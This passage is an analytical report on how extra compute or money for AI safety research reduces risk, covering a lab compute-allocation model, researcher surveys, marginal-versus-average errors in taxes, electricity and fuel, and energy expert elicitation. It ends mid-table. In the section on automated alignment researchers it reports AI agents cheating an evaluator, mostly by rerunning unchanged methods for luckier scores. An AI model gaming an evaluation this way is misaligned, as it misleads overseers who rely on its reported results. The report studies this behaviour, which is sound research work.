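Grantmakers usually decide where to send new money, but a laboratory that wants more safety research this year mostly has to reassign chips it already has, because laboratories buy compute long before they use it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that Anthropic, for example, gets most of its compute through multi-year commitments. Giving more chips to safety research therefore means taking them from other work. If they were serving customers, customers get less use of the current models. If they were used for capability research, which makes models more powerful, the next model arrives later, and the delay itself changes the risk.

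The response curve R(x) depends only on the total that goes to safety, so it can't represent the effect of where those resources come from. Two laboratories could give the same number of chips to equally good safety teams and get different reductions in risk because they took the chips from different uses. Public commitments tend not to specify the source. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured so far on aligning superintelligent AI, but that percentage doesn't determine which other uses would get less compute.

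### Customers or capability research

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the two sources in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. His model follows one laboratory through a "takeoff period", from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where it outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Gan assumes that the laboratory gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers during that time. The closest figure he has for safety is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026, based on staff's best efforts to label their work.

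The pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving its share of the laboratory's compute slows it to 71% of its former pace. Because the laboratory's total compute doubles every six months, the halving delays the end of the takeoff period by only 4.1 months.

Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard at every later date. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since a laboratory also learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half rises with the square root of safety compute. If s is the safety share, the speed of learning relative to full speed is

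y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/0.05).

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore makes safety research only about a fifth faster.

The value that customers get also rises with the square root of their compute, so the last unit they receive is worth half as much to them as the average unit. Gan measures the loss from taking chips from either customers or capability research by the services that customers miss out on. Taking chips from customers reduces their services directly. Taking chips from capability research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need after the takeoff period.

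A regulator in the model wants to lower the probability of catastrophe as far as possible, while customers lose no more than a fixed amount of services. In the main comparison, they can lose 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period. If all of this pays for a constant safety share, safety gets 14.77% of compute and customers keep 35.2%. Gan then asks where the next unit of safety compute should come from. Capability research is the cheaper source if

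(hazard removed ÷ services lost) is greater for research than for customers.

The table gives both sides of this comparison for one more percentage point of compute. It converts Gan's hazard figures into probabilities, starting from the 57.7% chance of catastrophe that remains at this allocation.

| Source of the next percentage point | Fall in probability of catastrophe | Services lost, as a share of the takeoff period's | Fall per 1% of services |
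|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.4 points | 1.3% | 1.1 points |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the chips it later frees | 1.7 points | 2.1% | 0.8 points |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 1.7 points | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

Taking chips from capability research reduces risk more than taking them from customers, because safety researchers get more time before each new level of capability arrives. The laboratory also spends longer at each dangerous level, which adds risk, but this effect is smaller at the baseline values. Which source gives up less for the same reduction in risk depends on how much customers would gain from an earlier finish. The two sources break even if customers can use 63.5% of the laboratory's compute after the takeoff period. If customers can use more than that, it is better to take the chips from them.

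Moving a chip to safety research from capability research reduces hazard more than moving one from customers only if the laboratory learns at least about a sixth as much from safety research as Gan assumes. If it learned nothing, moving chips from capability research would raise the risk, because the laboratory would spend longer with dangerous models and gain no knowledge from the delay. So whether more safety compute raises or lowers risk can depend on where the chips come from.

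### Total and marginal effects in Gan's scenario

Readers are most likely to remember the paper's block effects. With the 11.5% budget and all the extra compute coming from customers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the full-speed probability is lower.

Both results depend on spending the safety compute early. Safety gets more than a third of all compute at the start, and its share returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to the endpoint. Customers lose just as much under the constant share of 14.77%, but the probability falls only from 75% to 57.7%, a drop of 17 percentage points rather than 24. The early schedule does better because safety work done early protects the laboratory for longer, and because customers lose less when compute is scarce and the models are still relatively weak.

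The next table uses Gan's formulas and baseline values to show the marginal effects at intermediate points. Each figure is the fall in the probability, in percentage points, when one more percentage point of compute moves from customers to safety for the whole takeoff period.

| Probability at full speed | First extra point, from a 5% safety share | Average per point, from 5% to 14.77% | Next point, from 14.77% |
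|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A laboratory that gave safety 14.77% and relied on the average would overestimate the effect of the next percentage point by about a quarter if the starting probability was 75%, and by more than half if it was 25%. A laboratory that still gave safety 5% and relied on the same average would underestimate the effect of the first additional point.

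Gan's comparison of the two sources applies to the last column, since it starts from a laboratory that has already almost tripled its safety share. By his formula, the break-even point rises from about 54% when customers have given up 2.3% of their services to 95% when they have given up 30.2%. Beyond that, capability research is the better source even if customers could use every chip it frees, because they have so little compute left that each further unit is worth a great deal to them. The model's conclusion that compute should come from customers would therefore be wrong for a much larger programme.

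None of these probabilities was estimated from data. Gan takes the 75%, and the 40% he assigns to a 12-month pause, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, where the 40% applies to a regime of strict safety checks. He says his numbers show what the example's judgements imply. He also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period.

The marginal effect of compute depends on y(s), a curve that Gan chose separately from the judgement about the pause. That judgement concerns an extra year of safety research at the usual 5% share, so it determines only how much a year of such work achieves. On Gan's curve, 1% more safety compute speeds up learning by 0.25% at the starting share. The curve assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the first extra point in the table then removes 2.3 percentage points of risk. It would remove 1.2 if three quarters of the learning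 needed none, and 0.5 if nine tenths needed none. A year's pause would have the same effect in all three cases.

Whether extra safety compute should come from capability research or from customers also depends on facts that outsiders know only roughly. With the 11.5% budget, capability research is the better source if it takes more than 64% of compute at full speed, however much customers can use. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes from the 2026 figures that extra safety compute should come from capability research. That seems the more likely reading, but the 73% also includes free users and Anthropic's internal use, so the share for research could still be below 64%. One estimate puts research and development at about half of OpenAI's compute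 spending in 2025, well below 64%.

How the value of services to customers grows with their compute matters even more. If it grew with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, the break-even point would be 240%, so taking compute from capability research would always sacrifice less. If it grew with the three-quarters power, the break-even point would be 43%, and taking compute from customers would sacrifice less even if they could use none of the freed chips. Gan calls this a choice about how to value services, which measuring safety research could not settle.

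### Asking AI researchers about compute

Surveys are another way to estimate the value of compute, though those that have asked about it cover AI research in general. In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI researchers in the United States about the resources they needed. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analysed 410 complete and 123 partial responses.

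Two of the questions come close to separating an average effect from a marginal one. The first was how important various factors had been to the success of the respondent's most significant recent project. The second was what respondents would choose to spend the extra money on first if the budget of their current or latest project had doubled.

| Resource | Very or extremely important to past success | First priority if the budget doubled |
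|---|---|---|
| Talent | 90% | 52% |
| Large amounts of compute | 52% | About 20% |
| Data | 51% | About 20% |

Half the researchers thought that compute had been very important to their success, but only a fifth would make buying more of it their first priority. Respondents could call every resource important but could choose only one first priority, so the gap between these figures doesn't establish that compute is worth less at the margin than on average. The figure for talent also falls sharply between the two questions.

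The budget question doesn't fully measure a marginal effect either. Doubling a budget is a large change, and a researcher's first priority shows only what they would buy first. A researcher who would start by hiring a programmer might then spend most of the money on chips. The survey could have come closer to a marginal effect by asking how much further the project would get with 10% more compute and the same staff, and then with 10% more staff and the same compute.

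The answers also depend on how much compute people already use. According to CSET, the heaviest users were more worried about access to compute and chose it more often as their first priority. If all researchers had the same diminishing returns to compute, the heaviest users should have been the least interested in buying more. They presumably do a different kind of work, in which compute is still a constraint at much higher levels of use. Only 29% of respondents worked in industry, so the typical answer may be a bad guide to the laboratories that train the largest models. The answers are also four years old.

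AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked researchers how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been over a past decade if one input had been halved. The median estimate was 25% less progress with half as much researcher effort, 35% less with half as much funding, and 50% less with half as much work on training datasets.

This uses the same method as asking what half of a research field would have achieved, and the answer can be converted to a marginal effect in the same way. A loss of 25% means that the first half of the effort produced three quarters of the progress. If progress grows as a power of effort, the marginal effect of researchers is 42% of their average effect.

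| Change to the past decade | Median loss of progress | Marginal ÷ average, power curve |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 25% | 0.42 |
| Half the funding | 35% | 0.62 |
| Half the work on training datasets | 50% | 1.00 |
| Computing costs fall to a fifth instead of a twentieth | 60% | 0.66 |

For the last row, respondents were asked to imagine that the cost of hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of the actual 20. That is about half as large a fall on a logarithmic scale, but it means the same money would have bought a quarter as much compute at the end of the period. The ratio of 0.66 is based on that quarter. Misreading the question as being about half the compute would give 1.32, which implies increasing returns to compute, when the answer points to diminishing returns. The 0.66 is still rough, because the shortfall would have built up gradually over the period, and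 laboratories facing higher prices might have spent more money or worked harder on efficient algorithms.

Respondents may have misunderstood the questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the questions in a larger survey in October 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For every input, they received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. Someone who answers 100% for researcher effort claims that half the researchers would have made no progress in ten years. Grace and colleagues suspect misunderstandings, and the remaining answers also varied widely. Respondents still thought on the whole that slower falls in hardware costs would have reduced progress the most, but this was the only question that removed more than half of an input.

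The AI Futures Project met a similar difficulty with labour when it asked researchers how much AI assistance was currently multiplying productivity in improving AI algorithms. The answers came to about 1.2, but the project published an estimate of 1.05. A member of the project explained that respondents were likely to underestimate how much of a gain in labour fails to become a gain in progress, and that at least two had apparently not understood the difference between the two kinds of gain. A researcher who writes code 20% faster but has no more chips still has to wait for the same experiments to run.

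If this accounted for the whole gap, 1% more effective labour with the same compute would produce about 0.27% more progress. The calculation is only illustrative, because the project reached the two figures mostly separately and they applied to different years. A critic worried that correcting 20% to 5% after seeing the answers could hide something important, and asked whether the project could word a question that needed no correction. The member replied that a smaller correction would be enough if respondents had to explain how they got from faster labour to faster progress. Requiring an explanation seems sensible for questions about compute too, since readers can't spot the mistake from a number alone.

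All of these questions are about progress in AI, so the answers are a poor guide to AI risk. Faster progress can raise the risk, so the answers don't even determine the direction of the effect. The questions are also about changes in the world's total compute, not about moving compute from one group to another. And safety research may need compute in different proportions from the rest of the field. If the ratio of 0.66 applied to safety learning in Gan's model, in place of his 0.25, the first extra percentage point of compute would remove about 6 percentage points of risk instead of 2.3. A survey of general AI researchers can't show which ratio is closer to the truth for safety research.

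### Measured returns on alignment tests

Researchers can measure some effects of safety compute directly, at least on tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned safety research to AI agents and recorded how their results improved as they worked. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

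Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on a single high-end chip and sent the result to a separate evaluator. They could then read each other's results and try again. A method's score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance it closed. This fraction was combined across three to five benchmarks, and failing to improve on any one of them made the whole score zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

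The best score rose over time for all ten problems. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The people had no chance to test and improve their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, so a full 48-hour search with five agents costs less than $1,000, not including the chips for training.

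Every method got the same 30 minutes of training, so these curves show returns to searching for longer, not to training a model for longer. A search of about 150 methods used about 75 hours of chip time for training. A laboratory could have used those hours for ten long runs instead, and the study doesn't show which would have been better.

The best score so far also tends to rise as more methods are tried, even if the methods don't improve. Suppose that 150 methods were equally good and that chance errors in the scoring had a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best score would be nearly 5 points too high after ten methods and about 8 points too high after all 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and some of the agents exploited it. The researchers confirmed 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and 26 of those attempts involved rerunning an unchanged method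 in the hope of a luckier score.

Luck doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the methods also did well on tests that the agents couldn't see. For each of the ten problems, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. Models trained with the agents' methods also behaved better in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and results there improved as benchmark scores rose. A laboratory could remove most of the bias from its estimate of the marginal effect of search by plotting these hidden results against hours of search.

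A second experiment was closer to the work of a large laboratory. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and raised its score on the simulated conversations to 65%. The version that Anthropic released scored 72% after its full alignment training. The 7-point difference isn't the effect of any additional resource, because the experiment didn't add the full training on top of the agent's work. It also doesn't show how much Anthropic's alignment training achieved, because the agent was optimising this score while Anthropic presumably had other aims as well, and the early version had already been through some training relevant to alignment.

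### From a test score to risk

Suppose a laboratory did know how many points another block of compute would add to a safety score m. If compute affected risk only through that score, its marginal effect would be

(fall in risk per point of m) × (points of m per unit of compute).

Experiments like this one can estimate the second factor, but the first is still a matter of judgement, and people can disagree about it much more than about the experiment. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, more compute closes another 5% of the gap to perfect behaviour on the tests, and risk falls in proportion to the score. Someone who thinks the tested behaviours account for a fifth of the risk would then expect a reduction of 10 basis points, while someone who thinks they account for a hundredth would expect half a basis point.

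It is also doubtful that risk falls in proportion to the failures a benchmark detects. A catastrophe might come from something a model does once in a million conversations, which a benchmark with a few hundred questions would hardly ever detect. Halving the failures the benchmark does detect could halve the rate of the rare failure too, or leave it unchanged. Training a model to pass a test can also weaken the connection between the score and the behaviour people care about. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so they used several. They didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a model might well receive before release.

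Compute can affect risk without changing the score. The chips may have come from capability research, in which case the calculation should include Gan's delay. A company might release a model sooner because of a good score. Many of the failures in the study are also well known and embarrassing for companies that sell AI systems, so laboratories would probably have worked on them anyway. In that case, the extra compute affects risk only by bringing a correction forward by some months.

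Gan says researchers would have to measure four things to test his predictions, including the rate at which particular safety work reduces hazard. He defines safety knowledge by the reduction in hazard, and warns that publications and evaluation tasks measure something else. A benchmark score could stand in for that reduction only if someone had shown that models with better scores cause fewer serious incidents, for example by comparing scores with records of what deployed models did.

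Extra compute may help less with the problems that matter most than it does on the tests. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark yet, so agents have nothing to optimise, and that others may appear only when a model works on its own for days. A two-day experiment uses about a hundred times as much chip time as a 30-minute one, so the compute used for 150 attempts at curbing flattery would be enough for only one or two attempts at a failure that takes days to appear.

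## Experiments on whether people confuse marginal with average values

Nobody can say how often experts use an average effect in place of a marginal one when they estimate AI risk, because nobody knows the true marginal effects. Taxes, electricity and fuel are easier to study. A tax schedule fixes how much a person owes on the next dollar of income, so researchers can check people's beliefs and behaviour against it. They have found that many people use the average where they need the marginal value. Others treat a curve as a straight line, as if every unit had the same effect.

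### Taxes

Liebman and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Schmeduling*, call the first error "ironing", because it flattens the schedule. In their example, someone earns $80,000, pays $16,005 in tax and would pay 30% on any further income. This person notices that a fifth of their income goes in tax and behaves as if every dollar were taxed at 20%. If offered another $1,000 of work, they expect to keep $800 but would keep only $700. Liebman and Zeckhauser don't think everyone mistakes the marginal rate for the average rate completely, and suggest that a person might instead think the 30% rate is 25%.

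Liebman and Zeckhauser looked for ironing in data from before and after 1998, when the United States introduced a tax credit for families with children. A fixed credit lowers a family's total tax but, for most families, leaves the tax on the next dollar unchanged. Parents who iron would conclude that extra work now pays better. The paper reports suggestive evidence of ironing, but the evidence is indirect because nobody asked the parents what rate they thought they were paying.

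De Bartolome (1995), in *Which tax rate do people use*, tested for this error in a laboratory. Subjects worked from a tax table like those the US tax authority prints, and even with the table in front of them, many used their average rate as if it were their marginal rate. Dividing the tax by the income gives the average rate, but finding the marginal rate from such a table requires comparing the tax on two incomes. Tax software could do this for people, but according to colleagues of Liebman and Zeckhauser, the summary that TurboTax printed at the time gave the average rate and left out the marginal one. To find the marginal rate, users had to redo their return with a different income.

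Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020), in *Measuring "Schmeduling"*, estimated how common ironing is by asking people to forecast the US federal income tax schedule and giving them an incentive to be accurate. A person's forecasts at several incomes can show which shortcut they use, as in the example of the $80,000 earner. In the table, that earner's tax is rounded to $16,000, and the 30% rate is assumed to apply up to $100,000.

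| How the person forecasts | Tax on $40,000 | Tax on $80,000 | Tax on $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies their own average rate to every income | $8,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| Extends a straight line from their own tax bill at their marginal rate | $4,000 | $16,000 | $22,000 |
| Knows the schedule | Between $4,000 and $8,000 | $16,000 | $22,000 |

All three people know their own tax bill, so asking about it would not tell them apart. In their preferred analysis, Rees-Jones and Taubinsky estimated that 43% of the population irons. They found no evidence that people use the second shortcut.

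If the other 57% knew the right rate, a group of people like the $80,000 earner would on average put their marginal rate at 25.7%. Nearly half the group would have made the full error and the rest none, but the average alone could suggest that everyone had made a mild error. The median answer would be correct at 30%, but it would drop to 20% as soon as ironers became a majority. Surveys of experts often report medians, which protect against ironing only while most respondents avoid it. Surveys of real taxpayers have found plenty of errors about marginal rates, but the size and direction of the errors vary between surveys, many of which were small or unrepresentative.

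### Electricity

People might be better at telling marginal from average prices when they pay them every month. *Do Consumers Respond to Marginal or Average Price?* (Ito, 2014) studied 40,729 households in Orange County, California, from 1999 to 2007. Two electricity companies, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric, divide six cities there along a boundary they drew in the 1940s, decades before the cities set their own borders. Households can't choose their supplier, and those on either side have similar incomes, homes and education, so they make a good comparison when the two companies charge different prices.

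From 2001, both companies used five price tiers, so each additional unit of electricity cost more once a household's monthly use passed certain thresholds. If households paid attention to the marginal price, many should have stopped just short of a threshold. Ito found no such clustering at any threshold, even where the price of the next unit jumped by more than 80%.

This could have meant that households ignored prices altogether, so he needed periods when the marginal and average prices moved in different directions. There were several, because the companies changed their tiers independently. In 2002, 2003 and 2007, San Diego Gas & Electric's marginal price for households in the fourth tier was lower relative to its neighbour's than it had been in 1999, while its average price was higher. These households used less electricity relative to those across the boundary, as they would if they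 were responding to the average price.

Ito then used all the monthly bills to estimate how much consumption changes when each price changes by 10%.

| Prices included in the analysis | Effect of a 10% higher marginal price | Effect of a 10% higher average price |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal only | −0.34% | – |
| Average only | – | −0.51% |
| Both | +0.02% (indistinguishable from zero) | −0.54% |

Marginal and average prices often rise and fall together, so an analyst who had tested only the marginal price would have concluded that households respond to it. The same problem arises for anyone trying to infer from a funder's past decisions whether it used marginal or average effects.

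Households can't know exactly how much they will use in a month, so Ito also tested whether they respond to the expected marginal price, and found that they don't. In a third analysis, he estimated from the data how much weight households put on prices at different levels of use. About 91% of the weight was on prices at or below the household's own level, spread almost evenly, as it would be if households responded to the average price.

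The error defeated the purpose of the tiers, which was to save electricity. Ito calculated that Southern California Edison's 2007 tariff increased total consumption by 0.27% compared with a single flat price. Heavy users' average price rose only a little, while light users paid less and used more. If everyone had responded to the marginal price, consumption would have fallen by 2.33%.

Ito did not ask households what they believed, and some may never have calculated a price. A family that cut back after a large bill would produce much the same data. Ito found that households responded to the prices of previous months rather than the current one, which fits this explanation. Ignoring the marginal price may even have been sensible, because the median bill was only $60 a month, and finding the marginal price meant deciphering a complicated bill and tracking daily use, which most customers had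 no way to see.

Later research supports the main finding. *Nonlinear pricing, biased consumers, and regulatory policy*, an article on how sellers and regulators should set prices when buyers make this error, cites evidence that people also respond to the average price of water. It cites further evidence from electricity in Shaffer's *Misunderstanding nonlinear prices* (2020). Shaffer estimates that misunderstanding the tariff cost one group of households the equivalent of 10% of their annual electricity spending.

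### Fuel economy

People might confuse marginal and average values for taxes and electricity tariffs only because the true schedules are hard to read. Fuel use follows a much simpler curve, since a car that does m miles per gallon uses 10,000/m gallons to travel 10,000 miles. Over that distance, raising fuel economy from 15 to 16 miles per gallon saves 42 gallons, but raising it from 34 to 35 saves only 8. Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency* explains that the psychologists Richard Larrick and Jack Soll have drawn attention to how much fuel a small improvement to an inefficient car can save.

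In their first experiment, 77 college students ranked five car replacements by how much fuel each would save over 10,000 miles. The table lists the replacements in order of actual fuel savings.

| Change in miles per gallon | Gallons saved | True rank | Students' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 28 | 198 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 16 to 20 | 125 | 2 | 3.73 |
| 34 to 50 | 94 | 3 | 1.18 |
| 22 to 24 | 38 | 4 | 4.86 |
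| 42 to 48 | 30 | 5 | 3.29 |

Sixty percent of the students ranked the changes by miles per gallon gained, and 10% ranked them by the percentage gained. Only 1% put them in the correct order.

In the second experiment, 74 students said how much they would pay for cars that differed only in fuel economy. They were told that a basic model that did 15 miles per gallon cost $20,000, and were asked to imagine driving 10,000 miles a year. Most students' prices rose in a straight line with miles per gallon. On average, they would pay $1,890 extra for 19 miles per gallon and $16,760 extra for 55. With fuel at $2.80 a gallon, a ten-year life for the car and a 3% discount rate, the savings are worth about $3,350 and $11,600. The students thus undervalued the smaller improvement by nearly half and overvalued the larger one by more than 40%. The slope of their straight line was wrong almost everywhere,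 and it didn't match the true average saving, which someone who irons would have applied throughout.

The third experiment tested a remedy on 171 adults aged 18 to 75. A town has 100 vehicles that do 15 miles per gallon and 100 that do 34, and each travels 10,000 miles a year. The town can replace the first group with vehicles that do 19 miles per gallon, or the second with vehicles that do 44. The second option adds ten miles per gallon instead of four, but the first saves more than twice as much fuel:

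- From 15 to 19 miles per gallon, each vehicle's use falls from 6.67 to 5.26 gallons per 100 miles, which saves the town 14,035 gallons a year.
- From 34 to 44 miles per gallon, it falls from 2.94 to 2.27 gallons per 100 miles, which saves 6,684 gallons a year.

Of the people who saw the options in miles per gallon, 25% correctly chose the first, compared with 64% of those who also saw them in gallons per 100 miles. Fuel use rises in a straight line with gallons per 100 miles, so subtraction gives the right answer.

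People also make this mistake outside these experiments. E2e's *Current Projects*, a page on research into energy efficiency, reports that people make it "in test after test". Action Teaching's *The MPG Illusion* offers teachers a quiz in which most students think that going from 20 to 50 miles per gallon saves more fuel than going from 10 to 20. The first change saves 3 gallons per 100 miles, and the second saves 5. These reports are less rigorous than a controlled replication, but teachers can easily repeat the test in class because the right answer is easy to check. Fuel-economy labels in the United States now also show fuel use per distance, though less prominently than miles per gallon.

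### Whether AI experts would make the same errors

Liebman and Zeckhauser list nine conditions they expect to make marginal prices hard to perceive, and most of them apply to spending on AI safety. Returns are probably nonlinear. Any benefit comes years later and depends on many grants together, so a funder can't tell what a single dollar did. New AI systems keep changing what money can achieve. People may also have a misleading number available, such as the average result of past grants. If Liebman and Zeckhauser are right that more of these conditions mean more ironing, people should mistake average for marginal values at least as often in AI safety as taxpayers do. But the list is a conjecture about people who face a schedule that somebody else knows, such as a tax schedule, and nobody knows the schedule of returns to AI safety spending.

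AI experts have to estimate the schedule itself, which makes ironing harder in one respect. A household can work out its average price from its bill and its consumption, but a funder has no comparable record of how much risk its spending has removed so far. Some people construct an average anyway, for example by dividing the whole field's effect by its headcount. Others, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, start from the next dollar when they draw their curves. The share of taxpayers who iron, 43%, is therefore a poor estimate of the share of AI experts who would.

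The size of the error wouldn't carry over either. The $80,000 earner who irons is wrong by a factor of 1.5. At today's safety spending, the error about AI risk could range from almost nothing on Jones's curve to a factor of about six in the microdoom model. Its direction can differ too. Tax rates rise with income, so the average rate understates the marginal rate, whereas the average effect of safety spending overstates the marginal effect if returns diminish. An expert who understands the distinction but assumes the wrong curve could still misjudge the effect of the next million dollars by a factor of a hundred.

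Expertise seems to help when the tax schedule is easy to look up. Liebman and Zeckhauser cite a 1957 study which found that British solicitors and accountants knew their marginal tax rates. But they add that professional economists struggle to calculate the rates that welfare recipients face, because several programmes withdraw benefits at once. Economists know what a marginal rate is, so their difficulty must lie in working out the schedule. AI experts face a similar difficulty, but have no published rules to work from.

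The fuel-economy results apply more directly, because "dollars per basis point" has the same defect as miles per gallon. If a funder has $1 billion to spend, lowering the price of a basis point from $400 million to $200 million would let it remove 5 basis points instead of 2.5. Lowering the price from $100 million to $80 million would let it remove 12.5 instead of 10. Both improvements are worth 2.5 basis points, though the first lowers the price by ten times as much. Someone who judges by the fall in price will make the same mistake as Larrick and Soll's students, however well they understand AI. Quoting basis points per $1 billion would remove the problem, as gallons per 100 miles did for many of the people choosing vehicles.

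Nobody can choose a unit that makes the response curve for AI risk linear until the curve's shape is known. If returns are logarithmic, experts could reason in doublings of spending, but if returns follow Jones's curve, dollars would work better at today's spending.

Researchers could still test how well AI experts work out a marginal effect when they are given the risk curve. They could show grantmakers an invented table of risk at several levels of spending, tell half of them the average effect as well, and ask everyone how much the next $10 million would reduce risk. Because the researchers would have made up the table, they could score every answer. If the grantmakers who were told the average gave answers closer to it than the others did, some errors in real estimates probably also come from confusing marginal with average effects, and better questions could reduce them.

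## Expert elicitation at several budget levels in energy and health

Governments that fund energy research, like funders of AI safety, need to know how much they would gain by spending more. Since 2007, researchers in the United States and Europe have asked each expert to estimate the same outcome at several budgets. Subtracting one answer from the next gives the block effect of the extra money. The experts never have to state an average effect, so they have little opportunity to confuse it with a marginal one.

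Experts in these surveys usually estimate what a technology will cost in 2030. *The Future Prospects of Energy Technologies*, by Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, reviews the surveys and compares the cost reductions they imply with what past data suggest.

### How the surveys worked

Anadón, Bosetti and colleagues surveyed 30 American and 30 European experts in 2010 for *Expert Judgments about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy* (2012). Each expert spent two to five hours on an online questionnaire, which began with background information, including recent cost estimates and current government spending on nuclear research, development and demonstration ($466 million a year in the United States and $800 million in the European Union).

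The questionnaire was also designed to reduce the experts' overconfidence. Nemet, Anadón and Verdolini, in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, describe the American version, which showed experts how badly scientists had judged their own uncertainty about the speed of light. Experts then gave their 90th and 10th percentiles before their median, so that they wouldn't start from a best guess and add a little on either side. Finally, they had to imagine circumstances in which the true value fell outside their range.

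Each expert chose the reactor they thought would be most commercially viable in 2030 and estimated what it would cost to build at four levels of annual public spending: the current budget, the budget they would recommend, half their recommended budget, and ten times their recommended budget. They also listed what the money should achieve in their top four research areas, which made them consider which parts of a reactor could improve through research. Anadón and colleagues suspect that some experts relied on the history of nuclear costs instead of considering each part.

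In April 2011, 18 of the experts met in Venice, where they could see everyone's answers and change their own. Few changed their cost estimates more than marginally, although the Fukushima accident had happened weeks before.

In its surveys, Erin Baker's group at the University of Massachusetts instead asked experts for the probability that a technology would reach a particular goal if it received each of several set amounts of funding. Analysts later converted the answers into costs. This format is the closest to what a survey on AI risk would need, because it produces a probability for each budget.

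### Nuclear power

In the 2012 survey, the experts expected research to have little effect on the cost of nuclear power. According to the curve that Anadón and colleagues fitted to the answers, each doubling of the research budget would lower the 2030 cost of existing designs by 1.4%, and the cost of next-generation large reactors and small modular reactors by 5.1%.

On this curve, every doubling of the budget lowers the cost by the same percentage, so each additional dollar achieves less than the one before it. If a next-generation reactor would cost $5,000 per kilowatt at the current American budget, doubling the budget would save $257 per kilowatt. Doubling the budget again would save another $243 but require twice as much additional money.

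The experts said that returns would start to diminish at roughly $3 billion a year, more than six times the American budget. If they meant that returns are constant up to that point, the fitted curve has the wrong shape near the current budget. The curve gives an effect of $73 per kilowatt for the next $100 million, while a straight line from the current budget to the curve's cost at $3 billion gives $26. Even if we accept the experts' answers, the survey leaves a threefold uncertainty about the marginal effect, because few of the answers were about budgets just above the current one.

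Most of the experts still wanted much larger budgets, commonly two and a half to three times the current level. They expected research to lead to safer reactors and better ways to manage waste, benefits that a question about cost doesn't measure.

Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, pooled answers from 55 of these experts with answers from 12 others whom Carnegie Mellon University researchers had interviewed in person. The 12 estimated costs only for the current budget. In the pooled answers, a 1% larger budget was associated with a 0.084% lower cost, after controlling for the type of reactor and expert.

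The paper reports this elasticity as an 8% reduction in cost for each doubling of the budget. But an elasticity describes the effect of a small change, and multiplying it by 100 assumes that the last dollar of the doubling achieves as much as the first. On the paper's own curve, doubling the budget multiplies the cost by 2 to the power −0.084, which is a reduction of 5.7%. The 8% figure therefore overstates the effect of a doubling by about two fifths, even though the specialists who reported it had measured the response to different budgets.

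The same paper also groups budgets into three levels: low, the expert's recommended budget, and ten times that budget. Costs were about 14% lower at the recommended budget than at the low level, and 22% lower at the highest level. For an expert who recommended tripling the current budget, moving from the low level to the recommended one adds twice the current budget and cuts the cost by about 14 percentage points. Moving from there to the highest level adds 27 times the current budget and cuts the cost by another 8 points.

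These figures may exaggerate how quickly returns diminish. Anadón and colleagues thought that experts might only distinguish low, medium and high budgets, rather than respond to exact sums. If an expert takes off 10% for "medium" and another 10% for "high", and the high budget adds much more money than the medium one, dividing by dollars will show steeply diminishing returns that the expert didn't intend. The low group also mixes very different budgets. It includes half the recommended budget, and some experts recommended 20 times current spending, so their "low" budget could be ten times the current one.

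The level of the forecasts depended heavily on which experts were asked. Industry experts expected costs about a third higher than academics did. According to the fitted curve, changing costs that much would take a 40-fold change in the research budget. Anadón and colleagues suggest that people in industry think more about permits, labour and materials.

But these differences largely cancel out when an analyst compares the same expert's answers at different budgets. Adjusting for each expert's general optimism or pessimism changed the estimated reduction per doubling only slightly, from 5.7% to 5.2%. That is a strong reason to ask every expert about every budget. If academics had answered only for the high budget and industry experts only for the low one, research would have looked far more effective than either group believed.

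### Solar power and carbon capture

The experts thought that research would do much more for solar power. Anadón, Liu and colleagues combined five surveys of 66 experts from 2007 to 2011 in *The impact of expert selection, elicitation design and R&D assumptions*. One of these was Bosetti, Catenacci and colleagues' *The Future Prospect of PV and CSP Solar Technologies*, in which 16 leading European experts estimated how public research spending would change costs. The pooled analysis converts the answers into the cost of a unit of electricity in 2030. The next table shows the effect of each budget step, calculated from the pooled results as a percentage of the corresponding cost at the low budget.

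| Forecast | Low to middle budget | Middle to high budget |
|---|---|---|
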